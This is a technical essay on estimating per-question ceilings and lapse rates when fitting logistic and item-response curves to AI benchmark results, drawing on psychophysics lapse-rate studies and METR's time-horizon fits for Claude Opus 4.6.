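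Marginal maximum likelihood would favor whichever of the two gives abilities closer to a normal distribution. That may be reasonable for schoolchildren, but the abilities of the models AI companies release aren't normally distributed.

Questions that differ from one another provide better evidence. If systems reach nearly 100 percent on question B but stay at 90 percent on question A, a ceiling on A is the natural explanation. Without that ceiling, B's curve would have to rise sharply towards 1 just before t reaches 2.20, and a logistic curve can't do that. The argument still depends on B's curve being logistic. The same ambiguity affects other ability scales that researchers infer from test scores, including Epoch AI's cross-benchmark scale. A forecaster who puts release date on the horizontal axis can at least observe that variable.

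San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx proved in 2014 that if each respondent's ability is a separate unknown, with no assumed distribution, the question parameters of the three-parameter model are not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine their values. Reversing the scoring turns a floor into a ceiling, so the result also covers a model with a ceiling and no floor.

### A slip parameter with a proof behind it

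The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") avoids the problem by having no continuous ability scale. It describes each respondent by which skills on a list they have. An expert specifies which skills each question requires. Respondents who have all the required skills pass question i with probability 1 − s_i, where s_i is the slip parameter, and everyone else passes by guessing, with probability g_i.

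The ceiling is therefore still 1 − s_i, but it is now the pass rate of an actual group of respondents. In the logistic model, the ceiling is a limit that no respondent reaches, and its value depends on how the curve continues beyond the data.

Gu and Xu proved in 2019 exactly when the slip parameters, the guessing parameters and the shares of respondents with each combination of skills are identifiable. They assumed that every combination of skills occurs and that skilled respondents do better than unskilled ones on each question. The conditions are then:

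1. Each skill has at least one question that requires only that skill.
2. At least three questions require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills belong to exactly the same remaining questions.

A test of a single skill needs at least three questions to supply as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Two questions have four possible results (both right, both wrong, or one of each in either order), and since the shares of these results add up to 1, they supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, namely a slip rate and a guessing rate for each question and the share of respondents who have the skill. With a third question, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

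The proof assumes that experts have listed the skills correctly and that each respondent either has a skill or lacks it. The second assumption is a crude description of language models, which improve by degrees. Identifiability also describes what could be learned from unlimited respondents, so the proof doesn't show that 12 systems are enough to estimate the model.

### Averaging the questions

An evaluator who knew every question's curve could average the curves to get the expected score on the whole test. The ceiling of that average is the average of the d_i. The average is itself a four-parameter logistic curve if the questions differ only in their floors and ceilings, but generally not if they also differ in difficulty.

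Two questions are enough to show this. Both have slope 1 and no floor. Question A is easy, with difficulty −3 and a ceiling of 0.80. Question B is hard, with difficulty 3 and a ceiling of 1. The average of their two curves has a ceiling of 0.90. If it were a logistic curve with that ceiling and no floor, the quantity in the last column would rise in equal steps.

| Ability θ | Question A | Question B | Average p | ln(p/(0.90 − p)) |
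|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.019 | −3.84 |
| −3 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.201 | −1.24 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.047 | 0.405 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.649 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.953 | 0.876 | 3.61 |

The steps are about 2.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.7. Scores rise more slowly in the middle, after systems have mastered A and before they make progress on B.

A forecaster could easily mistake this slowdown for the ceiling. A logistic curve with no floor passes exactly through the average scores at θ = −4, −2 and 0, and it levels off at 0.43, less than half the true value. The error will usually be smaller on real tests, because they contain questions of many difficulties, which smooths out the steps. But it can still be serious for a test that combines an easy set of questions with a much harder one.

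### Ceilings for questions in AI benchmarks

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues brought per-question ceilings to language-model evaluation in 2021, in a study of question-answering leaderboards. They called the ceiling "feasibility" and meant it to capture questions that no system could get right, for instance because of annotation errors.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name in a full four-parameter model called PSN-IRT. One small neural network takes the identity of a language model and produces its ability, and another takes the identity of a question and produces its slope, difficulty, floor and ceiling. The logistic formula combines these into a probability of passing, and training adjusts both networks to fit the observed passes and failures. Zhou and colleagues applied PSN-IRT to 12 language models and 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They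 chose eight models that were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and added four weak ones to spread out the scores.

That is a lot of data about each model but very little about each question. Every question has four parameters and only 12 answers. Twelve passes and failures can form only 4,096 patterns, so thousands of questions must share a pattern with another question, and the data can't distinguish questions with the same pattern. PSN-IRT also treats each model's ability as a free number with no assumed distribution, as in San Martín and colleagues' proof. Training details may therefore affect which of several equally good solutions it finds.

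Adding a fourth parameter hardly improved prediction. Zhou and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and had the model predict them. Going from three parameters to four raised the accuracy of PSN-IRT from 79.65 to 79.98 percent. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.8510 to 0.8485. They also fitted conventional item response models in four ways, and the fourth parameter lowered the AUC in three of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there was no consistent pattern. Even the small gain in accuracy may be an accident of training, since going from one parameter to two had lowered accuracy by almost 4 points.

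The four-parameter version ranked the models more consistently. When Zhou and colleagues estimated abilities separately from two halves of the test data, both halves put the 12 models in the same order. With the three-parameter version, the halves disagreed on the order of 4 of the 66 pairs. They also refitted the four-parameter version to random subsets of the questions, and the ceilings correlated at 0.90 or more with those from the full set. Because the answers came from the same 12 models each time, these correlations show that the ceilings are repeatable but don't establish that they are correct.

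Zhou and colleagues attribute low ceilings mostly to vague or badly specified questions, especially in science. Their example, which has a ceiling of 0.18, is a question in Chinese that asks what reaction occurs when a eutectic mixture (a blend that melts at a single temperature) is heated to its eutectic temperature. They suggest that the question may be ambiguous. A clearly worded puzzle about the order in which three golfers finished has a ceiling of 0.997. They did not check how many of the low-ceiling questions were faulty.

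The averages for whole benchmarks suggest another explanation.

| Benchmark | Average difficulty | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (applying scientific theorems) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | −0.24 | 0.83 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | −0.84 | 0.89 |
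| ARC-C (school science) | −1.16 | 0.95 |

Across all 11 benchmarks, the order from hardest to easiest is almost the same as the order from lowest ceiling to highest, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Hard questions may well contain more mistakes, because fewer people can check them. But the same pattern would appear if the fitted ceilings reflected difficulty rather than mistakes.

That mistake is easy to make with 12 models. For example, suppose eight strong models all have an ability of 3, four weak ones have an ability of −1, and half of the strong models but none of the weak ones pass a question. The question could have difficulty 3, slope 1 and a ceiling of 1, or difficulty 0, slope 2 and a ceiling of 0.50. Both curves give each strong model a 50 percent chance of passing, and both make it likely that all four weak models fail (93 percent under the first curve and 78 percent under the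 second). But for a future model with an ability of 6, the first curve predicts a pass rate of 95 percent and the second predicts 50 percent.

An average ceiling of 0.64 on GPQA Diamond would cap expected scores at 64 percent, but the leading model in the Vals AI results has since scored 95.45 percent. Memorised answers could explain part of the 31-point excess, but most of the questions with low ceilings were probably too hard for the 12 models in the study. A forecaster who had used 0.64 as the ceiling in a trend model would have ruled out the possibility that models would cross any threshold above 64 percent.

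## Occasional failures on easy tasks and the fitted curve

Estimating a ceiling for every question takes thousands of respondents, so forecasters usually fit a single curve and fix its ceiling at 1. But AI systems fail some tasks that are well within their ability, and a few of these failures can flatten the whole curve, changing its predictions for much harder tasks. Perception researchers have studied this problem in human observers since the 1980s, and METR encountered it in 2026 when it re-examined its time horizon estimates.

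### The cost of an unexpected failure

Maximum likelihood chooses the curve with the lowest total loss, where the loss for each attempt is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. If a curve predicts a pass rate of 0.999 on an easy task, a pass adds 0.001 to the loss and a failure adds ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. Lowering the prediction to 0.98 reduces the loss from a failure to 3.9 and increases the loss from each pass by only 0.019. The lower prediction therefore fits better unless the system passes more than about 156 such tasks for each one it fails.

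A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 can lower its prediction for easy tasks only by shifting sideways, which spoils the fit in the middle of the range, or by becoming shallower. The best fit is usually much shallower, and because the curve has only one slope parameter, it flattens at the hard end too.

In a logistic model with no ceiling, a failure adds more to the log loss when the task is easier. For a task at a distance z = a(x − m) above the midpoint, a failure adds ln(1 + e^z), which is almost exactly z once z exceeds 3. A failure at z = 15 therefore adds about 15, and there is no upper limit. A ceiling d below 1 sets a limit because the predicted chance of failure never drops below 1 − d, so no failure can add more than ln(1/(1 − d)). That limit is 5.3 for a ceiling of 0.995 and 3.9 for a ceiling of 0.98.

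Least squares is much less sensitive to such failures. A failure adds 0.81 to the sum of squares if the curve predicted a 0.9 probability of success, and 0.998 if it predicted 0.999, so flattening the curve reduces the penalty only slightly.

### An example with three task lengths

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 1 minute, 100 at tasks that take 15 minutes and 100 at tasks that take 3 hours 45 minutes. It passes 90 of the 15-minute attempts and 60 of the longest. The table shows how the maximum likelihood estimate of the time horizon depends on the system's results on the one-minute tasks and on what the evaluator assumes about the ceiling.

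| Passes on one-minute tasks | Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | Fixed at 1 | 6.0 hours | 60 minutes |
| 96 of 100 | Fixed at 1 | 8.3 hours | 43 minutes |
| 96 of 100 | Fixed at 0.995 | 7.9 hours | 45 minutes |
| 96 of 100 | Estimated at 0.969 | 6.5 hours | 56 minutes |

Four failures on the easiest tasks raise the 50% horizon by more than a third, although the system did no better on any task. The failures lower the fitted curve at one minute and make its slope shallower. The new curve predicts a pass rate of 88 percent at 15 minutes, slightly below the observed 90, and 61 percent on the longest tasks, slightly above the observed 60. No data constrain the curve beyond the longest tasks, so with a shallower slope it reaches 50 percent at a much longer task length. The 80% horizon gets shorter because it lies on the short-task side of the point around which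 the curve tilts, where the new curve is lower.

A ceiling of 0.995 corrects little of this, because it allows for one failure in 200 and the system fails one in 25. If the evaluator instead estimates the ceiling from the data, the curve passes through all three observed rates and both horizons return most of the way to their original values. This works because the one-minute tasks are so easy that the system's success rate on them is almost equal to the ceiling.

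### Lapses in perception experiments

In a common type of perception experiment, an observer sees two displays and says which one contained a faint pattern. The experimenter varies the strength of the pattern and fits a curve to the share of correct answers. The curve's floor is 0.5 because an observer who guesses is right half the time. Its ceiling is 1 minus the lapse rate, which is the share of wrong answers that do not depend on the pattern's strength, such as those caused by a blink. An observer who misses 4 percent of the displays guesses correctly on half of those, so the lapse rate is 2 percent.

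Experimenters commonly fixed the lapse rate at zero. Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed that a single lapse can then nearly halve the fitted slope. Their example is an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. With one trial left, the observer has made no mistakes in the last block, which uses the strongest pattern, and the fitted slope is 1.045. On the final trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the pass rate in that block from 100 to 98 percent and the fitted slope to 0.560. If the experimenter lets the lapse rate vary, the fit puts it at 0.014 and the slope at 1.062, close to its value before the mistake.

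That lapse occurred at an unusually high intensity, so Wichmann and Hill ran 672,000 simulated experiments to find out how much lapses matter in ordinary designs. Each experiment had six intensities, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 trials at each. The intensities followed one of seven patterns, some clustered near the middle of the curve and some reaching close to the top. The true lapse rate ranged from 0 to 5 percent. Wichmann and Hill fitted the results once with the lapse rate fixed at zero and again with it free to vary from 0 to 6 percent.

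With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. The threshold, here the intensity halfway up the curve, was off by up to about 8 percent of the range of intensities. The errors were largest for patterns that included intensities near the top of the curve. More trials did not reduce the bias, but they narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. With 960 trials, the true value often lay outside the 95 percent interval.

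Fitting the lapse rate instead of fixing it at zero cut the largest threshold error to about 4 percent of the range. Wichmann and Hill called the resulting estimates "essentially unbiased" for experiments with at least 480 trials. With only 120 trials, these fits overestimated the slope somewhat. When lapses were rare, this error was at least as large as the error from fixing the rate at zero.

They also tried fixing the lapse rate at small values above zero, but this worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of the chosen value. In Wichmann's own experiments, rates ranged from 0 to 5 percent, even for a single observer, so no fixed value would have been safe.

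Two features of this advice do not carry over easily to AI. The upper limit of 0.06 reflects a belief that a person who lapses more often than that needs to be motivated or replaced, but a test with many wrong answer keys can have a ceiling far below 0.94. Also, although freeing the lapse rate improved the estimates of slope and threshold, Wichmann and Hill found that the estimated lapse rate was a poor guide to the true one, because lapses are rare and only those at high intensities are noticeable in the data. Perception researchers can accept this because they care about the rest of the curve, but a forecaster predicting when models will reach a pass rate close to the ceiling needs an accurate estimate of the ceiling.

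### Why freeing the lapse rate can fail

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated Wichmann and Hill's simulations. He confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes serious bias, but he could not reproduce their claim that letting it vary removes the bias. Systematic errors remained in both the threshold and the slope. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that these errors were especially large when an adaptive method chose the intensities during the experiment. The documentation of quickpsy, a software package for fitting these curves, describes a smaller rerun that agrees with Prins about thresholds. It used 160 trials per intensity but only ten simulated experiments per condition, compared with Wichmann and Hill's 2,000.

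The cause is a shortage of trials near the ceiling. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* illustrates this with a simulated observer who never lapses. The observer completes 3,000 trials at five intensities, but the expected pass rate is only 87 percent even at the highest intensity. The best fit gives a lapse rate of 6.6 percent and a slope of 1.27, when the true values are 0 and 1. Curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10 percent fit the data about equally well because they are nearly identical over the tested intensities and differ noticeably only above them.

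Prins's remedies all bring in more information about the ceiling:

- Experimenters can add "free trials", which are so easy that any failure is almost certainly a lapse.
- They can estimate one lapse rate for all the conditions of an experiment, so that many more trials contribute to it. A hierarchical model does something similar across observers by letting each person's estimate draw on everyone else's.
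- When an adaptive method chooses the intensities, it can include trials near the ceiling whenever these would do most to reduce the uncertainty in the threshold and slope. Prins calls this the psi-marginal method.

Palamedes Toolbox also recommends a prior that suits the observers, since young children lapse at different rates from trained adults.

When none of this is possible, fixing the lapse rate may be the better choice. In *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, Prins and Kingdom (2018) fix it at 0.02 for an example with 50 trials at each of five intensities. They concede that this value is certain to be slightly wrong, but such data contain too little information to estimate a better one.

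### METR's time-horizon curve

METR's tasks play the part of the patterns in these experiments, with short tasks as the strong patterns. In a note from March 2026, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. They take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Each AI model typically attempts every task eight times. METR then fits a separate curve for each model:

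p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. The formula is the four-parameter curve with x = ln t, m = ln h, a = −β, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

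The task length at which the model succeeds with probability q is

h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, that is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. A shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart and a steep one puts them close together.

Until 3 March 2026, the program also added a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. According to METR, the penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and shortened the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Failures on easy tasks also make the curve too shallow, and removing the penalty did not correct for them.

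### How a better record lowered the estimate

METR tested the effect of these failures using Claude Opus 4.6's results, which gave the longest 50% horizon of any model it had measured by then. It changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

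These horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately. The value of β rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

| Task length | Pass rate predicted from the real results | Pass rate predicted from the edited results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

Without the early failures, the fitted curve no longer has to allow for a 2 percent failure rate on one-minute tasks, so it can follow the decline in the model's results on longer tasks more closely. This makes the curve steeper. It crosses the original curve at about five hours, and is higher to the left of that point and lower to the right. The 80% horizon is to the left of the crossing, so it gets longer, while the 50% horizon is to the right and gets shorter.

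The edit reduced the 50% horizon substantially only for Opus 4.6. A weaker model fails many tasks that take several hours, and those failures determine the right-hand side of its curve. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so it depended more on the slope and less on results from tasks of similar length.

However, the 9-hour figure is not a corrected estimate of the model's horizon. Some tasks that take a person ten minutes are hard for an AI model, and failing them is evidence about its ability. The edit removed those failures along with the careless ones. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* draws the same distinction for perception experiments, where errors on the easiest stimuli can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. Only errors that persist however easy the stimulus becomes count as lapses.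 If some of the failures on tasks under 15 minutes were due to difficulty, a proper correction for slips would put the horizon between 9 and 12 hours.

### Other curves for the same results

A less drastic remedy is to keep the results and change the curve. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including one with a "reliability ceiling" that multiplies every predicted pass rate by 0.995. METR took this value from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. METR says it did not consider the exact figure carefully.

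A second alternative fits a single slope, β, to all models together. METR first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average and found that predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, so it adopted one slope for all of them. A few odd failures by one model can then hardly change the slope of its curve. Prins's remedy similarly shares a parameter across conditions, but that parameter is the lapse rate rather than the slope. If all models sometimes fail on easy tasks, the shared slope will still be too shallow.

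The Cauchy curve replaces σ(z) with 1/2 + arctan(z)/π. It has a ceiling of 1 but approaches it very slowly. At z = 10, the logistic curve predicts a failure rate of about 0.005 percent and the Cauchy curve predicts 3.2 percent, so a failure there adds 3.5 to the log loss instead of 10. The Cauchy curve also approaches 0 slowly, so it predicts occasional successes on extremely long tasks.

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and models failure, like death, as an event that becomes more likely as the task goes on. Its failure rate on short tasks shrinks as a power of the task length, much as the logistic curve's does, so it also leaves little room for occasional failures on those tasks. The two curves differ mainly on long tasks, where the Weibull curve's pass rate falls towards zero faster.

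The table compares four of the fits for Opus 4.6. METR gives horizons adjusted for errors in the task lengths, along with the percentage change from the adjustment. The unadjusted figures for all but the first curve are approximate and are calculated from these numbers.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a ceiling of 1 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours |
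| Logistic with a ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours |

The reliability ceiling shortened the 50% horizon by less than an hour, while deleting the short-task failures shortened it by three hours. Opus 4.6 probably failed short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, as the system did in the example with three task lengths. A lower ceiling would have changed the estimate more, but METR had no measurement to base one on. Across all the curves METR considered reasonable, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest.

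METR tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining results and comparing its predictions with the omitted ones. The logistic curve with a common slope did best on both squared error and likelihood. The ordinary logistic curve, the curve with the reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and a flexible local regression did about equally well behind it, a group that did not include the Cauchy curve.

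These results favour sharing the slope, but they provide no evidence that a ceiling of 0.995 is better than a ceiling of 1. They also don't test the predictions that matter most for the strongest models, which are those for tasks of 12 or 24 hours. The curves differ on those tasks, but the suite has few of them. Most of the families that METR left out contain tasks well within the suite's range, where the curves are nearly the same.

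Errors in the task lengths complicate the comparison further. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If an hour-long task is recorded as taking ten minutes, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task and flattens the fitted curve. To correct for this, METR added more errors to the lengths, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to lengths without errors. The adjusted estimates for Opus 4.6 are much closer together, between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, and the reliability ceiling then changes the horizon by only about half an hour. Some apparent failures on easy tasks may therefore be failures on longer tasks that were mislabelled. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, since adding similar errors sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

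The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon more than the choice of curve does. METR's confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks, often extend a factor of two in both directions, and most of the estimates from alternative curves fall inside them. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40 percent, to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks.

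### What the shortest tasks contribute

METR's suite already includes 66 tasks that take people between a second and a minute, which are similar to Prins's free trials. These tasks seem almost unnecessary when the ceiling is fixed at 1, since METR found that dropping them changed the horizons by less than 10 percent.

The shortest tasks matter far more when the ceiling is fitted rather than fixed. A participant in an online forum fitted a four-parameter curve to METR's published data, using each task's average pass rate across models. The ceiling came out slightly above 1 with the shortest tasks included and fell to 0.7 without them. The check was informal, and the participant had an AI model write the code and did not examine it closely. But the result is what one would expect from Prins's work. Without very easy tasks, curves with ceilings of 0.7 and 1 can fit the data nearly equally well,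 so small irregularities in the data determine which fits better.

The value above 1 is also a warning, because no system can pass more than 100 percent of its tasks. A forecaster who estimates the ceiling from the data has to restrict it to possible values, as Wichmann and Hill did. Fitting one ceiling for all models would also make the estimate more stable, but the assumption that they share a ceiling is weaker for AI models than for the conditions of a perception experiment. Although all models face the same faulty tasks, stronger models may make careless errors less often than weaker ones.

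### Horizons at higher reliability

The May 2026 version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes a logistic curve for each model and mentions no reliability ceiling. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. As models' 50% horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

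METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 percent, but not for 99 percent. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. The formula for the horizon shows how sensitive. With a ceiling of d, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability q becomes

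h(d/q − 1)^(1/β)

For the curve with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds if the ceiling is 1 and about 6 seconds if it is 0.995. If the ceiling is 0.99 or lower, there is no 99% horizon.

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two trends resemble each other. This is plausible as long as the ceiling is well above the reliability level being measured. A user who needs 99 percent reliability would also have to know whether new models fail less often on easy tasks, which cannot be inferred from the trend in 50 percent horizons.

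### From hours to months

The difference between a 9-hour and a 12-hour horizon is log₂(12/9), or 0.42 doublings. On the trend across successive models, that is a delay of 1.7 months if horizons double every four months, or 2.9 months if they double every seven.

If slips inflated every model's horizon by the same factor, the whole trend would be too high by a constant number of doublings. Its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would still be correct, but every crossing date would be 1.7 months too early, whether the threshold was a 40-hour or a 2,000-hour task.

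But the inflation varied between models. Deleting the short-task failures substantially affected only Opus 4.6, and the old penalty on β² had lengthened the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Inflation that grows towards the end of the series also makes the trend too steep.

Suppose a forecaster draws a line through two models released two years apart, and the newer one has a horizon of 12 hours, six doublings above the older one. The doubling time is then 4 months. If the newer model's true horizon is 9 hours and the older model's is correct, there were only 5.58 doublings, each taking 4.3 months. The forecast for a 40-hour task moves from 6.9 months after the newer model's release to 9.2, a delay of 2.3 months. For a task of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the delay is 4 months. A line through many models would move less, because a single inflated horizon has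 less influence on its slope.

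## When data can determine the ceiling

A fitting program will return a ceiling for almost any set of scores, even scores that never came close to a ceiling. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on how far up the curve the scores reach. In the running example (ceiling 0.90, slope 2 per year, floor 0), scores from before the midpoint barely constrain the ceiling, while scores from the following two years determine it to within a few percentage points.

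### Below the midpoint

With a floor of 0, the pass rate is p = d σ(a(x − m)). When x is far below m, σ(z) is almost exactly e^z, so

p ≈ d e^(a(x − m))

ln p ≈ (ln d − am) + ax

Plotted against x, this is a straight line with slope a and intercept ln d − am. The ceiling d and the midpoint m appear only in the intercept, so the data cannot determine them separately. Multiplying the ceiling by k and moving the midpoint later by (ln k)/a leaves the line unchanged.

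In the running example, raising the ceiling from 0.90 to 1 requires moving the midpoint later by ln(1/0.90)/2, or 0.053 years (about 19 days). The curve with a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint of 0.053 is 0.7 percentage points above the true curve when the true pass rate is 24 percent. The gap reaches 1 point when the true pass rate is just under 30 percent. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error at a pass rate of 24 percent is 3 points.

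The exact pass rate bends slightly below the exponential approximation, by a fraction p/d, where p is the pass rate and d is the ceiling. This shortfall is the first separate effect of the ceiling. At a pass rate of 5 percent, the shortfall is 5.6 percent with a ceiling of 0.90 and 5.0 percent with a ceiling of 1, a difference of about 0.03 percentage points in the score.

A fitting program can also adjust the slope, which makes the problem worse. The curves in this table have slopes of 2.12, 2 and 1.92, and all pass through the true scores at years −1 and 0.

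| Year | Ceiling 0.80 | Ceiling 0.90 (true) | Ceiling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| −0.5 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.239 |
| 0.0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| 2.0 | 0.791 | 0.884 | 0.974 |

The three curves differ by less than one percentage point up to the midpoint, but two years later they are 18 points apart. Even if the scores at years −1 and 0 were exact, an evaluator would need about 32,000 independent attempts at year −0.5 to separate a ceiling of 0.80 from one of 0.90 by two standard errors.

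Strictly speaking, the ceiling is still identifiable. If the floor is 0 and the curve really is logistic, three exact pass rates at equal intervals are enough. Writing r for 1/p, the solution is

1/d = (r₁r₃ − r₂²)/(r₁ + r₃ − 2r₂)

Below the midpoint, the estimate can tolerate almost no noise. The true scores at years −1, −0.5 and 0 give the correct ceiling of 0.90, but the formula gives 0.73 if the middle score is one point too high and 1.37 if it is one point too low.

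### Which scores carry the information

The derivatives of the curve show how much each parameter moves the pass rate at a given point. With a floor of 0 they are

∂p/∂d = σ

∂p/∂m = −adσ(1 − σ)

∂p/∂a = d(x − m)σ(1 − σ)

Here σ is short for σ(a(x − m)), the share of the climb completed so far. The effect of the ceiling grows with σ and approaches 1 on the plateau. The other two effects contain the factor σ(1 − σ), which approaches zero at both ends of the curve. The next table shows how small changes to the running example affect the pass rate, in percentage points.

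| Year | Ceiling raised by 0.01 | Midpoint 0.01 years earlier | Slope raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the first two rows, the ratio between the effect of a higher ceiling and the effect of an earlier midpoint is nearly the same, so either change can explain the data about equally well. By year 3 only the ceiling affects the pass rate, so the pass rate measures the ceiling directly.

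On the plateau, estimating the ceiling is therefore the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin. If a system makes n independent attempts and passes each with probability d, the observed pass rate has a standard error of

√(d(1 − d)/n)

For 200 attempts and a ceiling of 0.90 this is 0.021. Halving it takes four times as many attempts.

The attempts have to be independent, and ten attempts at each of 200 questions can provide less information than one attempt at each of 2,000. Repeating questions makes the estimate of the ceiling more precise if the failures are slips, but if they come from wrong answer keys, repeating them adds no evidence about how common such errors are in similar questions.

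Before the plateau, the forecaster must estimate the slope and midpoint from the same scores as the ceiling, which increases the error in the ceiling estimate. Suppose an evaluator tests one model every half-year from year −1, each on 200 independent questions, and fits all three parameters by maximum likelihood. The ceiling's large-sample standard error is then as follows.

| Models tested | True pass rate of the last model | Standard error of the ceiling |
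|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.023 |

A standard error of 1.0 for a number between 0 and 1 means the data contain practically no information about it. Adding the four later models cuts the error by a factor of more than 40. To get the same precision from the first three models alone, the evaluator would have to give each about 370,000 questions instead of 200.

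These figures are optimistic because they assume that the trend is exactly logistic and that noise comes only from the choice of questions. Real models also scatter around the trend for other reasons.

### Profile likelihood

A single estimate with a standard error can misrepresent a ceiling that the data barely constrain. The usual formula for the error approximates the log-likelihood by a parabola around its peak, but the actual curve may be nearly flat over a wide range of ceilings and fall off on only one side. Forecasters can show the curve's shape with a profile likelihood. They fix the ceiling at a candidate value, fit the remaining parameters as well as possible, and record the log-likelihood. They repeat this for other candidates and plot the log-likelihood against the ceiling.

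The data determine the ceiling if the plot of log-likelihood against candidate ceilings, with the slope and midpoint refitted for each, has a sharp peak. A nearly flat plot means that changes in the slope and midpoint can compensate for almost any change in the ceiling. By a standard large-sample rule, a 95 percent interval for the ceiling contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

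This table shows how much the log-likelihood drops in the running example when the forecaster fixes the ceiling at a wrong value. Each model again answers 200 questions, and for simplicity each observed score lies exactly on the true curve.

| Models tested | Drop with a ceiling of 0.80 | Drop with a ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

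With three models, the interval includes every ceiling from 0.50 to 1. With five, the last of which scores 79 percent, it still includes both 0.80 and 1. The interval excludes these two wrong values only when the fit includes models from the plateau.

Profiling the ceiling also works with least squares, using the sum of squared errors in place of the log-likelihood. The profile also shows when a limit on the parameter sets the estimate. If the fit is still improving as the ceiling reaches 1, the program will report exactly 1 because it isn't allowed to go higher, and a reader who sees only the estimate could mistake it for a finding.

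### Ceilings inferred from the shape of the curve

Fits to real data sometimes give a precise estimate of the ceiling even when the scores stopped well short of it. This is possible because the logistic curve is symmetric, so it is steepest halfway between its floor and ceiling. If the floor is 0 and scores rise fastest at 0.45, the ceiling has to be 0.90.

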